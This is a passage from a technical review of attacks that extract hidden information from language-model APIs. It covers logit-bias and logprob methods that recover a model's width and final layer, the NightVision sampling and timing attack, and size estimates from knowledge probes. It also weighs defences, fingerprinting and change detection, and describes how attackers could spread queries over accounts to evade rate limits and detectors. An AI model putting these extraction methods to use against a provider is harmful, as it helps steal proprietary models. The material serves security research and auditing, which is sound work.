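Ellis and colleagues' description understates the access that OpenAI's older models give and probably overstates that of the newest ones. The error matters little for the older models, because an attack that needs only one logprob also works on an API that returns 20. But such an attack can't work on a model that returns none.

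Smaller providers may be more exposed. Smallest.ai's documentation page *Supported Parameters* lists both logit bias and up to 20 top logprobs for the company's Electron model. The API rejects requests for the logprobs of prompt tokens, but the reason given is response size, not security. The success of the 2024 attack on Electron would depend on whether the server calculates logprobs before or after adding the biases.

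Companies that run models themselves can expose even more. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, can return any number of scores. This could reveal the last layer of a model that a company has privately retrained, though it reveals nothing new about a model whose weights are public.

### Keeping biases and logprobs apart

Carlini and colleagues suggested a rule much like OpenAI's, under which customers could use either logit bias or logprobs, but not both in the same request. They estimate that the attack is 10 times cheaper with both. Their measurements imply a slightly larger difference, since the best method without logprobs takes 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the 0.25 needed by the reference-token method.

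The difference in price can be much larger. With logprobs, forced repetition brought the attack on gpt-3.5-turbo down to 0.29 tokens per logit. Without logprobs, an attacker has to send a separate nine-token query for each comparison, which takes about 33 tokens per logit, roughly 115 times as many.

Even so, the attack remains affordable. The table shows the estimated cost for a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000. It assumes the best method without logprobs, a limit of 10,000 queries a minute, and a price of about $5 per million queries, as implied by the 2024 estimates of Finlayson and colleagues.

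| Goal | Queries | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dimension only | 60 million | 4 days | $300 |
| Model image (4,096 full outputs) | 1.5 billion | 105 days | $7,600 |

Finlayson and colleagues argue that hiding logprobs is not enough in theory, because an attacker can still work out every logit from logit biases and the chosen tokens. They thought OpenAI was relying on the inefficiency of this method. But once one attacker has paid to recover a model's image and published it, anyone can use it to reconstruct further outputs far more cheaply.

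This objection is sound, but it is stronger for the hidden dimension than for the image. A competitor could easily afford $300 and wait four days to find the hidden dimension, but the 1.5 billion queries needed to recover the image, sent over more than three months, would be hard to hide. The calculation also assumes that the API gives consistent answers, which commercial services often don't.

OpenAI's version of the rule makes it somewhat easier for attackers to deal with inconsistent answers from different copies of the model. The gap between the top two logprobs identifies which copy answered. An API that returns only tokens hides this gap, but OpenAI's returns the ordinary top logprobs along with the token chosen after the bias is applied, so an attacker could discard answers from other copies.

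Any such rule must also cover the logprob of the chosen token. If an API accepted biases and reported the chosen token's logprob computed without the bias, a customer could force each token in turn with a bias of 100 and read its logprob, using one query per token. The API that Ellis and colleagues describe returns this logprob, and is safe from this attack only because it accepts no biases.

### Removing logit bias or replacing it with a block-list

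Removing logit bias is a stronger defence. Finlayson and colleagues considered it effective because, in 2024, nobody knew how to recover full outputs without logit bias. Ellis and colleagues have since estimated hidden dimensions without logit bias, but at 12 to 190 times the cost and with substantial errors.

Carlini and colleagues warn that other parameters, such as an unlimited temperature, could also reveal logits. In the three-token model, the least likely token appears in 0.24% of samples at the normal temperature of 1. At a temperature of 10 it appears in 24%, so a user could estimate its logit by counting how often it appears in a few hundred samples. In a real model, a high enough temperature would likewise make even the most obscure tokens appear. OpenAI's limit of 2 makes this much harder, because at that temperature the token in the example appears in only 3.9% of samples.

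The main drawback of removing logit bias is that developers use it. Carlini and colleagues cite work that uses it to constrain a model's output and to imitate fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. Finlayson and colleagues add that it lets customers block unwanted tokens, and they think removing it could make an API considerably less useful.

To preserve some of these uses, Carlini and colleagues propose replacing logit bias with a block-list of tokens that the model must not output. A customer could then ban a token but not promote one. They write that this would prevent their attack, but that is true only if the API calculates logprobs before applying the block-list.

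If the API calculated them afterwards, blocking a token would reveal its probability. As in their attack with a bias of −1, the top token's logprob would rise slightly, from y_top to y′_top, and the blocked token's probability would be

p = 1 − exp(y_top − y′_top).

Blocking a token with a probability of 0.01 raises the top logprob by 0.01005, and the formula gives 1 − exp(−0.01005) = 0.01. A bias of −1 would raise it by only 0.00634, so a block-list gives a slightly clearer signal. Both signals are hard to detect for very unlikely tokens.

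A long block-list could leak information even without logprobs. At temperature 0, a customer could block the chosen token, resend the query to find the runner-up, block that too, and continue until they had ranked the whole vocabulary. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues showed that complete rankings were enough to find the hidden dimension of Pythia-70M. But if the provider limited the list to 300 tokens, as OpenAI did for biases in early 2024, the customer would learn only the order of the top 301. That is far too few for this method, which also compares the same tokens across many prompts.

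### Limiting and detecting suspicious queries

A provider could instead keep logit bias but limit how often customers can use it on the same prompt. To find the hidden dimension, d, an attacker needs scores for more than d tokens under each prompt. If each query reveals five scores, a limit of d/5 biased queries per prompt gives the attacker at most d scores, which is too few.

For a model with d = 4,096, the limit would be 819 queries. That limit would not protect ada, whose hidden dimension is 1,024, because 819 queries would reveal about four times as many scores as the attacker needs. (The paper describes the limit as protecting models up to a chosen width, but by this arithmetic it protects models of at least that width.) The provider also can't base each model's limit on its width, because anyone who discovered the limit could calculate d. The provider would therefore need a single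 limit low enough for its narrowest model. For ada, this would be 204 queries, or 51 if each query revealed 20 scores.

Carlini and colleagues see two further problems. The provider would have to record every customer's prompts. It would also have to count queries across all customers, because otherwise an attacker could evade the limit by opening many accounts. A shared count creates a privacy risk, since a customer who found the limit for a prompt already used up, for example, would learn that somebody else had been sending it.

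Providers can also look for suspicious patterns in API queries. The simplest version of the attack would be easy to spot because it sends the same prompt 25,000 times, with large biases on a different set of tokens each time. Attackers can disguise this by mixing prompts, changing the biases and spreading the queries over many accounts. Researchers have proposed detectors for earlier kinds of model stealing, but Carlini and colleagues note that attackers can often evade them, so a reliable detector would have to be better than any that existed in 2024.

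OpenAI asks developers to attach a stable identifier for each of their end users, which helps it find people who break its rules. This is little use against attackers who write the program that calls the API, because they can make up the identifiers.

No one has published a test of rate limits or detection against this attack. Both would affect ordinary customers less than removing logit bias would, but would require the provider to monitor its customers more closely.

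### Changing the last layer

The attack depends on the last layer turning a short hidden vector into a much longer list of logits, so a provider could also defend against it by changing the model. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the last layer into two matrices with a non-linear function between them. The first would expand the hidden vector from d numbers to t, and the second would turn those into v logits.

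To remove the bottleneck completely, t has to be at least as large as the vocabulary size, v. With v = 100,000, the second matrix would contain at least 10 billion weights, more than an entire 7-billion-parameter model. The original last layer has about 410 million weights when d = 4,096.

A smaller t would require fewer weights, but t would then limit the rank of the outputs in place of the hidden dimension. With t = 8,192, the second matrix would have 819 million weights, and the outputs would normally have rank 8,192. An attacker would measure that rank instead of 4,096 and could recover the second matrix up to a linear map. The true hidden dimension would remain secret, but the provider would have doubled the size of the last layer and would still be leaking most of it.

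Finlayson and colleagues suggest moving to models that read and write text one byte at a time. Such models have no bottleneck, so the rank of their outputs doesn't reveal the width. They argue that this would fully prevent their attack and solve other problems caused by large vocabularies, such as models' difficulty with spelling. But a provider would have to train a new model from scratch, so they consider it the most expensive of the defences.

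### Adding fake dimensions

Carlini and colleagues also found a way to disguise the width of an existing model without retraining it. The provider adds extra columns to W, perpendicular to the original ones, and extends each hidden vector with random numbers to match.

In the toy model with d = 2 and v = 4, the columns of W are (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1). The provider could add a third column, (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0), which is perpendicular to both. If the random number for prompt 1 is 0.5, the logits change from (1, 2, 3, 0) to (0.95, 1.95, 3.05, 0). The order of the tokens stays the same and their probabilities barely change. But because the random number is different for each prompt, the outputs have rank 3 instead of 2.

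Extra columns that are too large noticeably change the model's predictions, but if they are too small, the singular values still drop at the true dimension and then drop again after the added dimensions.

The researchers demonstrated the method on GPT-2 Small by adding 256 columns to make its hidden dimension look like 1,024 instead of 768, and the attack reported the false width. The extra columns contain about 13 million weights and make the last layer a third larger. The published test shows the effect on the singular values but not on the quality of the model's text.

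This defence takes less work than adopting a new architecture, and it leaves logit bias and logprobs in place. However, it can only make a model look wider than it is. It also hides the true width without protecting the last layer, because the space that the attacker recovers still contains all of the original columns, although the attacker can't tell which directions are fake.

The random numbers also have to stay the same whenever a customer repeats a prompt. If the server drew new ones each time, an attacker could send the same query repeatedly and average the answers. Averaging 100 answers would typically shrink the random part to a tenth of its size, and the fake dimensions would begin to disappear.

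### Adding noise to the logits

A more direct approach is to add a small random number to every logit. This noise spreads in all directions, while fake dimensions add only a few, so the matrix of outputs has full rank. A provider would hope that the noise also hides the drop in the singular values, or at least makes the recovered weights less accurate.

In experiments they called preliminary, Carlini and colleagues tested how noise affects recovery of the final layer's weights, W. They added noise to logits they had already collected, keeping it the same for repeated queries of the same prompt, and recovered W again. They compared the result with the true layer for GPT-2, and with the layer they had extracted without noise for OpenAI's ada and babbage. They plotted the error at different noise levels but did not identify a level that would stop the attack. They expected the main drawback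 of noise to be harm to the models' answers, but did not measure it.

Khilar published figures for a toy model with a hidden dimension of 64 and a typical logit size of 1. The noise on each logit was independent, with a standard deviation between 0.0001 and 1.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Estimated hidden dimension | 64th singular value divided by the 65th | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
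| 0.0001 | 64 | 24,800 | 0.000003 |
| 0.001 | 64 | 2,490 | 0.000032 |
| 0.01 | 64 | 248 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 64 | 24.6 | 0.0029 |
| 1 | 64 | 2.56 | 0.036 |

The error in W grew in proportion to the noise, but the estimated hidden dimension was correct every time, even when the noise was as large as the logits. The attack finds the dimension from the position of the largest drop in the singular values, so it works equally well when that drop is much smaller. The noise is also spread thinly over every direction in the output, while the real variation is concentrated in 64 directions. Noise still affects the recovered weights because each row of the layer is calculated from the noisy scores for its token.

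Noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each logit would ruin a real model. It typically shifts the gap between two tokens' logits by about 1.4, which makes one token about four times more or less likely relative to the other. Moderate noise could therefore damage the recovered weights, but in this toy model no amount that customers would tolerate could conceal the hidden dimension.

That conclusion may not hold for every real model. If a model's outputs vary much less along some directions than others, noise would hide the weakest directions first, as rounding does in GPT-2 Small, and the estimated hidden dimension would be too low. An attacker can partly compensate by collecting more outputs, which strengthens the real directions relative to the noise.

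A provider could add noise only to the logprobs it returns, which would leave the generated text unchanged. This would affect only customers who use logprobs, for example to judge a model's confidence, by making the values less reliable. But if the API also accepted logit biases, the chosen tokens would still depend on the exact logits, so an attacker could ignore the noisy logprobs and find the logits by binary search over the biases. The noise therefore helps only if the provider also limits logit bias.

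### The case for leaving the API alone

Finlayson and colleagues doubt that providers should restrict their APIs because of this attack. They conclude that the benefits of the leak, which lets customers check for unannounced model changes, outweigh the harm to providers.

Their argument also rests on how little an attacker gains. Full outputs make it cheaper to copy a model's behaviour or reconstruct hidden prompts, but both were already possible. The effective defences either remove a feature that customers use or require a new model.

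Carlini and colleagues see no practical consequences of learning the last layer for now, and they leave open whether attacks like theirs are any more of a threat than ordinary imitation through an API. They are more worried that someone could extend the attack to recover more of the network, or use the last layer to improve other attacks on the model. Customers could also learn details of a provider's fine-tuning service by checking whether fine-tuning had changed the last layer.

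How serious this worry is depends on whether anyone can extend the attack to deeper layers. Nobody has yet done so for a commercial model, and the proofs and toy experiments suggest that it would be much harder than recovering the final layer. If we consider only the evidence about weights, Finlayson and colleagues have a good case against removing useful features. But OpenAI's compromise of keeping logit biases out of the returned logprobs barely affects most customers, and it makes the attack considerably more expensive.

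Logprobs can also leak information about a model's input. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed images to three open models and asked whether each image contained a particular object. They then trained simple classifiers to infer other facts about the image from the scores for the first word of the answer. Using only the top 20 scores from Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier was up to 83% accurate at identifying which of three kinds of noise the researchers had added to an image, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy was close to chance for objects in the background. A company that shows customers logprobs for private images or documents could therefore reveal more than the answer, even if its model's last layer were protected.

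## Estimating the hidden dimension without logit bias

Both groups that attacked commercial models in 2024 used logit bias to choose which tokens' scores they saw. In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues described an attack on APIs that accept no biases and return only the logprob of each generated token. Their method, NightVision, estimates the hidden dimension from these logprobs and then uses response times to estimate the number of layers and parameters. It doesn't recover the weights of the last layer, and they tested it only on open models.

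To find the rank of a model's outputs, an attacker needs scores for the same set of more than d tokens under more than d prompts. Without logit bias, the API returns a token's logprob only when the model samples that token. NightVision therefore samples each prompt so many times that thousands of tokens appear under nearly all the prompts.

### Making the next token unpredictable

After an ordinary prompt, a few tokens have almost all the probability, and most of the vocabulary would not appear in a million samples. Raising the temperature to 2, the highest value most APIs allow, flattens the probabilities somewhat. The choice of prompt matters more, because the probabilities are flattest after text unlike anything in the model's training data. NightVision therefore uses strings of five random characters from sources such as Arabic, Hebrew, Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols.

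In the paper's example of a good prompt, the 100 most likely tokens have 68% of the probability at the normal temperature and 14% at a temperature of 2. For a more predictable prompt, the figures are 95% and 34%.

An automated search finds the prompts by trying random strings, picking the one whose most likely next token has the lowest probability, and changing it one character at a time to lower that probability further. The attacker keeps the best 20,000 prompts and samples each up to a million times.

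### Keeping the tokens that the prompts share

The results form a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token. An entry is missing if the token never appeared for that prompt. NightVision removes the gaps by repeatedly deleting the row or column with the highest share of missing entries. In the small example below, "yes" means that the model produced the token at least once.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Token E |
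|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Prompt 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Prompt 3 | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Prompt 4 | yes | yes | yes | – | – |

Prompt 3 is removed first because 80% of its entries are missing, followed by token D and then token E. This leaves a complete table of three prompts and three tokens. Keeping all four prompts would have left only token B.

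The remaining tokens, which the researchers call the common set, have to number more than the hidden dimension, d, as in the 2024 attack. With a common set of 3,000 tokens, the rank can't exceed 3,000, even if d is 4,096. The high temperature doesn't affect the rank because it only halves every logit.

Ellis and colleagues prove how many samples are enough in the ideal case where every token is equally likely. The chance that a given token never appears in N samples is (1 − 1/v)^N. With D prompts, the expected number of tokens that appear under all of them is therefore

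v(1 − (1 − 1/v)^N)^D.

The theorem gives a value of N that makes this number larger than d with a chosen probability. For a vocabulary of 100,000, a hidden dimension of 4,096, 20,000 prompts and 95% certainty, N is about 875,000. Across all the prompts, that comes to 17.5 billion API calls.

Real probabilities are uneven, which increases the number of samples needed, but deleting the worst prompts reduces it. The researchers checked this on the output probabilities of a SmolLM model with 135 million parameters. The procedure needed fewer samples than a version of the theorem for uneven probabilities requires, but by no more than a small constant factor.

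### Finding the bend

With full lists of logits, the singular values drop sharply right after position d. In NightVision's smaller and noisier matrix, they decline smoothly to the level of the rounding errors, so the attacker has to look for a bend in the curve.

The method squares the singular values and takes the arctangent of each square. This moves all the large squares close to π/2 (about 1.571) and leaves the small ones almost unchanged. For example, a square of 1,000 becomes 1.570 and a square of 10 becomes 1.471, while a square of 0.1 stays at about 0.1. The curve then looks like a plateau followed by a slope. NightVision uses changes in steepness to find the region where the plateau ends, then picks the point in that region where the curve bends down most sharply. For OLMo-3 7B, the region ran from position 3,585 to 4,730, and the sharpest bend was within a few positions of the true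 hidden dimension, 4,096.

Finally, NightVision rounds the estimate up to a multiple of 128. This usually helps, but it rules out the right answer for a model such as SmolLM2-135M, whose hidden dimension is 576.

### Results on 32 open models

The 32 test models had between 135 million and 30 billion parameters and hidden dimensions from 576 to 4,096. The average error was 23%. The estimate was exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12.

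Many small models have a hidden dimension of 2,048, so guessing that number every time, without sending any queries, would have been exactly right for 11 of the 32 models. But the average error would have been about 41%, so NightVision does extract information, although it is far less accurate than the 2024 attack.

The average error was only 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which also needed fewer samples. The researchers suggest this is because each token passes through only a few experts. Width could also be part of the explanation, since none of these models had a hidden dimension above 2,048 and a narrower model needs a smaller common set.

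The largest errors, from 49% to 64%, were on ordinary models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families. Llama-3.1-8B has a hidden dimension of 4,096, but even with a million samples per prompt, NightVision searched for the bend between positions 1,655 and 3,077, so even the highest possible estimate was about 25% too low. The researchers say the sampled logprobs did not capture all the directions in which the model's outputs vary, so the estimate was only a lower bound and more samples would have raised it.

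This failure suggests that attacks on leading commercial models may also fail, since those models may well be wider than any model tested. An outsider couldn't recognise the problem from one estimate, but could check whether the estimate was still rising as they collected more samples.

### Timing the response to find the depth

Before a model produces its first token, it processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. Each layer's attention compares the tokens in the prompt with one another, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt's length, ℓ. The work in each comparison is proportional to d, and every one of the L layers repeats it. The rest of the network's work grows only in proportion to ℓ, so attention takes up most of the time on very long prompts. Ellis and colleagues therefore model the response time as

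T ≈ βLℓ²d + α.

The constants β and α depend on the hardware and software. The attacker estimates them by timing open models whose depth and width are public, then times the target on prompts of various lengths and solves for L.

Suppose the reference model has 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, and the target's response time grows 1.5 times as fast with ℓ². If the target has the same hidden dimension, it has 48 layers. But if the attacker mistakenly estimates its hidden dimension as 3,072, they will calculate 64 layers, because they can infer only the product of L and d from the timing.

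The parameter count follows from the depth and width if the attacker assumes a typical design. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, the formula is approximately

P = 2vd + 13Ld².

For a model with 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256, the formula gives the correct count of 8.0 billion parameters. It fails for mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and a hidden dimension of 2,048, so the formula gives 3.2 billion parameters instead of 30.5 billion. In their tests, the researchers used each model's actual proportions where they had them, but an outsider wouldn't know these for a secret model.

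For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the average errors were about 53% for both depth and parameter count, assuming the attacker already knows the true hidden dimension. When NightVision used its own estimate of the hidden dimension, the average errors were about 40% for the hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. The paper doesn't explain why depth estimates were more accurate with a less accurate hidden dimension. With a 65% error, the estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model would be either 2.8 billion or 13.2 billion.

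Some errors were much smaller, such as those for Qwen2.5-7B, which were 16% for depth and 14% for size. For models below 3 billion parameters, the errors were often over 100%, because attention no longer dominated the response time. The method also did poorly on two Granite models that accept only 4,096 tokens. For comparison, the researchers' formula implies that attention starts to dominate in Llama-3.1-8B at about 16,000 tokens.

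The researchers made these measurements on their own graphics processors, running one request at a time, whereas customers of a commercial service share its hardware. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on defending against timing attacks, notes that the time to the first token mostly reflects queueing and prefill. An attacker would therefore have to separate the delay caused by other customers from the model's own computing time. Calibrating on one type of chip and testing on another did not noticeably increase the errors, but this requires timing several models on the provider's hardware.

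### What an attack would cost

Timing takes about 10 million tokens, but estimating the hidden dimension takes a median of about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. At OpenAI's list prices for its GPT-6 models, the cost varies widely around this figure. The table assumes 40 tokens per call, 39 sent and one received, which is the average implied by the paper's largest budget.

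| Price basis | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $44,000 |
| Flat rate | $1 | $1 | $400,000 |
| gpt-6-sol | $2 | $10 | $880,000 |
| gpt-6-astra | $10 | $50 | $4.4 million |

In 2024, finding the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo cost at most $800. Time is also an obstacle. At 40 tokens per call, 400 billion tokens would require 10 billion calls, which would take about 23 months at 10,000 calls a minute. The provider could change the model during that time.

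Ellis and colleagues calculate that NightVision uses 12 to 190 times as many tokens as a 2024 attack that combines logit bias with a single logprob. This understates the difference because it assumes the older attack covers the entire vocabulary, although slightly more than d vocabulary tokens are enough to find the hidden dimension d. For two OLMo models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of about 100,000, the calculated ratio is 33. It would be about 800 if the calculation included only the vocabulary tokens the older attack needs.

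The prices are also partly hypothetical, because NightVision needs a logprob for every sampled token and some models no longer return any. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support logprobs, though they did get some from GPT-5.1. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned between 5 and 20 logprobs.

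Even where logprobs are available, they may not be stable enough for NightVision. The same paper shows that GPT-4.1's logprobs for the one-letter prompt "x" fluctuated over two weeks. NightVision fills each row of its matrix with logprobs from thousands of separate calls, so such fluctuations would add noise to an already faint bend.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

Someone who wants only the parameter count can estimate it by testing the model's factual knowledge, without using logprobs or timing. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, starts from earlier findings that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Better training can make a small model reason like a larger one, but a model can't deduce the founding year of an obscure museum, so it has to store that fact.

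Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and put them to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The average score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Reversing this relationship gives an estimate of a model's undisclosed size from its score. When Li predicted the size of each open model from the other 92, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and the 90% prediction interval extended by a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

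Each extra percentage point in the score raises the estimate by about 16%. The estimate also depends heavily on how Li calculates the score. The first version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on LessWrong, showed that the code replaced negative scores with zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion.

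Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and later revised the scoring and removed 89 questions. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Estimates this large rely heavily on extrapolation, because the calibration has only two data points above 1 trillion.

Refusals also make a model look smaller than it is. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes this drop to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller network.

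*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests memory differently, by measuring how accurately a model continues fragments of famous texts, such as classical literature and religious works. Almost every large model was trained on these texts, so differences in recall reflect a model's capacity more than its training data. The method gives a deliberately cautious lower bound on the number of parameters.

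Factual questions are much more practical than NightVision for estimating a model's total size. They work on models that return no logprobs, cost very little, and give estimates that include all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, at least approximately. But they can't be used to estimate the hidden dimension or the number of layers.

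## What the recovered information can be used for

The hidden dimension alone is enough for little more than a guess at a model's size. The model's image, the d-dimensional set of outputs it can produce, is more useful because two different models almost never have the same image. For two unrelated models with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and a hidden dimension of 512, the images normally share only one point, the output that gives every token the same probability.

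### Matching an output to its model

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M, whose developers published many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They took one full output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 as the test output. For each checkpoint, they collected enough outputs to span its image and used least squares to find the weighted sum closest to the test output. The difference was negligible only for the checkpoint that had produced the test output. The checkpoints just before and after it didn't fit, and neither did those of similar models.

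In the toy model with d = 2 and v = 4, suppose further training changes the row for token 4 from (2, −1) to (2, −0.9). Prompt 3 then gives the logits (2, −1, 1, 4.9) instead of (2, −1, 1, 5). The closest weighted sum of the old outputs is about 0.04 away from the new logits, a distance far larger than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. The auditor doesn't need to know the prompt, because the outputs for all prompts lie in the same image.

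Finlayson and colleagues suggest using a model's image, the set of outputs its final layer can produce, to catch a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. Adding a hidden prompt would not disguise the model. A match is strong evidence that the company is using the model, but a mismatch is only weak evidence that it isn't, because even slight fine-tuning of the last layer changes the image.

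Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, tried to close this loophole for LoRA, a popular method of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights W and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + AB, where A has only r columns and B has only r rows. The images of the original and fine-tuned matrices then share at least d − r dimensions and together span at most d + r, whereas those of two unrelated models would span 2d.

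Yang and Wu tested this on Gemma, an open model from Google with a width of 2,048, using LoRA with r = 16, 32 and 64. Even at r = 64, the two images can span at most 2,112 dimensions, compared with 4,096 for unrelated models. They report that the method still works after this kind of fine-tuning. Retraining the whole last layer would remove the exact overlap the method relies on.

A model's text can also reveal its origin after heavier changes. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for an owner who suspects that someone is selling a modified copy of their model. The owner collects text from the suspect service, calculates how probable each token is under the original model and several unrelated ones, and uses a small neural network to classify whether the pattern is closest to the original. The researchers tested the method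 on copies altered by fine-tuning, merging with other models, quantisation and new system prompts. At a threshold that falsely flagged 3% of unrelated models, it caught 54% of the copies of Llama 3.1 8B, all the copies of Qwen2.5-7B, and between 87% and 93% of the copies of each of the other four models tested.

This is weaker proof than a match with an image, but it is much harder to evade and works on services that return only text, so it looks like the more practical tool for catching unlicensed copies.

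### Reading a provider's updates

A customer who has recorded a model's image can also check later whether the model has changed, and roughly how. The table for interpreting the results comes from Finlayson and colleagues, except for the last column, which adds the evidence for each row.

| What has changed | Interpretation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the logits nor the image | No update | Follows from the mathematics, if the API gives consistent answers |
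| The logits but not the image | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that leaves W alone | Follows from the mathematics, but without a test |
| The image, by a low-rank amount | LoRA update | Only a proposal in 2024; Yang and Wu later tested a related method |
| The whole image | Full fine-tuning | The test on Pythia checkpoints |

To detect a LoRA update, Finlayson and colleagues proposed splitting the outputs from before and after the update into suitable factors, but left the algorithm to future work. Yang and Wu's count suggests a simpler method, which is to put both sets of outputs in one matrix and check whether its rank is only slightly above d.

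The label is also misleading. Developers often apply LoRA only to the attention layers, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* did in its tests. This leaves W unchanged, so the update would belong in the second row, where it looks the same as a new hidden prompt.

Finlayson and colleagues did not use the table on a live service. Checking one new output against a known image would have taken about 1,000 API calls for a model with d = 4,096 even before OpenAI's change of March 2024, and it would take far more now.

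*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a much cheaper way to detect changes, which ignores the image:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" several times, and record the top logprobs for the first token of each answer.
2. Do the same later.
3. Average each token's logprob over each set of answers, and measure how far apart the two sets of averages are.
4. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups, many times over. If the random groups are rarely as far apart as the real ones, the model has probably changed.

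Averaging reduces the effect of the small fluctuations that make single answers unreliable. The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. It scored an altered model higher than the original about 92% of the time and could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year. Asking the model 100 algebra questions instead would cost $332 a year and be slightly less accurate.

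They then monitored 189 live endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. None were among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed.

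Detecting a change in a model may not even require logprobs. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts, called border inputs, after which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose the two logits are equal, so each token appears half the time, and an update raises one token's logit by 0.05. At the normal temperature of 1, that token's share rises only to 51%, but at 0.01 it rises to 99%, so a few samples are enough to detect the change.

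The auditor finds border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Checking five of these prompts every hour would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best existing text-only method would cost $67 a year and was slightly less accurate in tests on open models.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One of these matches the public changelog of Together AI, a provider that had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. This independent confirmation makes it better evidence than the 37 suspected changes.

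However, neither of these cheap methods can distinguish a new model from a new graphics processor. The image can in some cases, because changing the hardware or hidden prompt doesn't affect W. This advantage for auditing is narrow, because most customers first want to know whether something has changed, and they can now find that out without the image.

### Signatures and forgeries

A provider could use the image as a signature to prove that its model did or did not produce a particular output, but the signature is easy to forge. A forger needs only d linearly independent outputs, because every weighted sum of them also lies in the image.

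In the version of the toy model that normalises its hidden vectors to length 1, two genuine lists of logits are (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1). A forger can average them to get (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which lies in the image. But the model could never produce this list, because the logits of tokens 3 and 4, x and y, always satisfy 5x² − 2xy + 2y² = 9, and the forged values of 1 and 0.5 give 4.5.

That equation describes the model's ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) propose checking outputs against the ellipsoid instead of the image. They generated outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B, gpt-oss-20b and two neighbouring checkpoints of Olmo 2 7B, then adjusted each model's outputs to fit the images of the others. The adjusted outputs had the other models' linear signatures but did not lie on their ellipsoids. In every case, the model that produced an output was its closest match by several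 orders of magnitude, even between the two Olmo checkpoints.

The only known general way to forge this signature is to recover the ellipsoid, and the number of queries for that grows as d³ log d. The log d factor arises because the attacker needs longer prompts after using every single-token prompt.

The outputs from babbage-002 would cost about $1,056, compared with the $12 that the 2024 attackers estimated for recovering its last layer up to a linear map. The researchers roughly extrapolate that fitting the ellipsoid would then take about four years on 64 processor cores. That might not stop a well-funded forger with more computers, but the price and computing time both rise steeply for wider models.

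This is still far from the security of cryptography, where the difficulty grows exponentially. Finlayson and colleagues also can't rule out a way to forge outputs without fitting the ellipsoid. If a model's final normalisation has no bias, reversing the sign of every centred logit gives another point on the ellipsoid. This forgery is trivial, but it is useless as an imitation because it makes the least likely token the most likely one.

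To check an output, a verifier reverses the multiplication by W, undoes the final normalisation layer's learned scaling and bias, and checks whether the resulting vector has length 1. The verifier needs the weights of these last steps but doesn't need the prompt or the rest of the network. Finlayson and colleagues compare this to a message authentication code, in which two parties share a secret key. Anyone who holds such a key can also forge messages, so the provider has to trust the verifier.

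One hypothetical use depends on a law that requires providers to give their ellipsoids to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied that its model had produced it, the third party could check the answer's logprobs against the provider's ellipsoid. But a dishonest user could save genuine outputs from many different prompts and arrange them so that their top tokens spell out an answer the model never gave. Each output would pass the check. To detect this, the third party would need a database of everything the model had ever produced, or a program that could infer the preceding text from each output and flag outputs whose preceding texts don't match.

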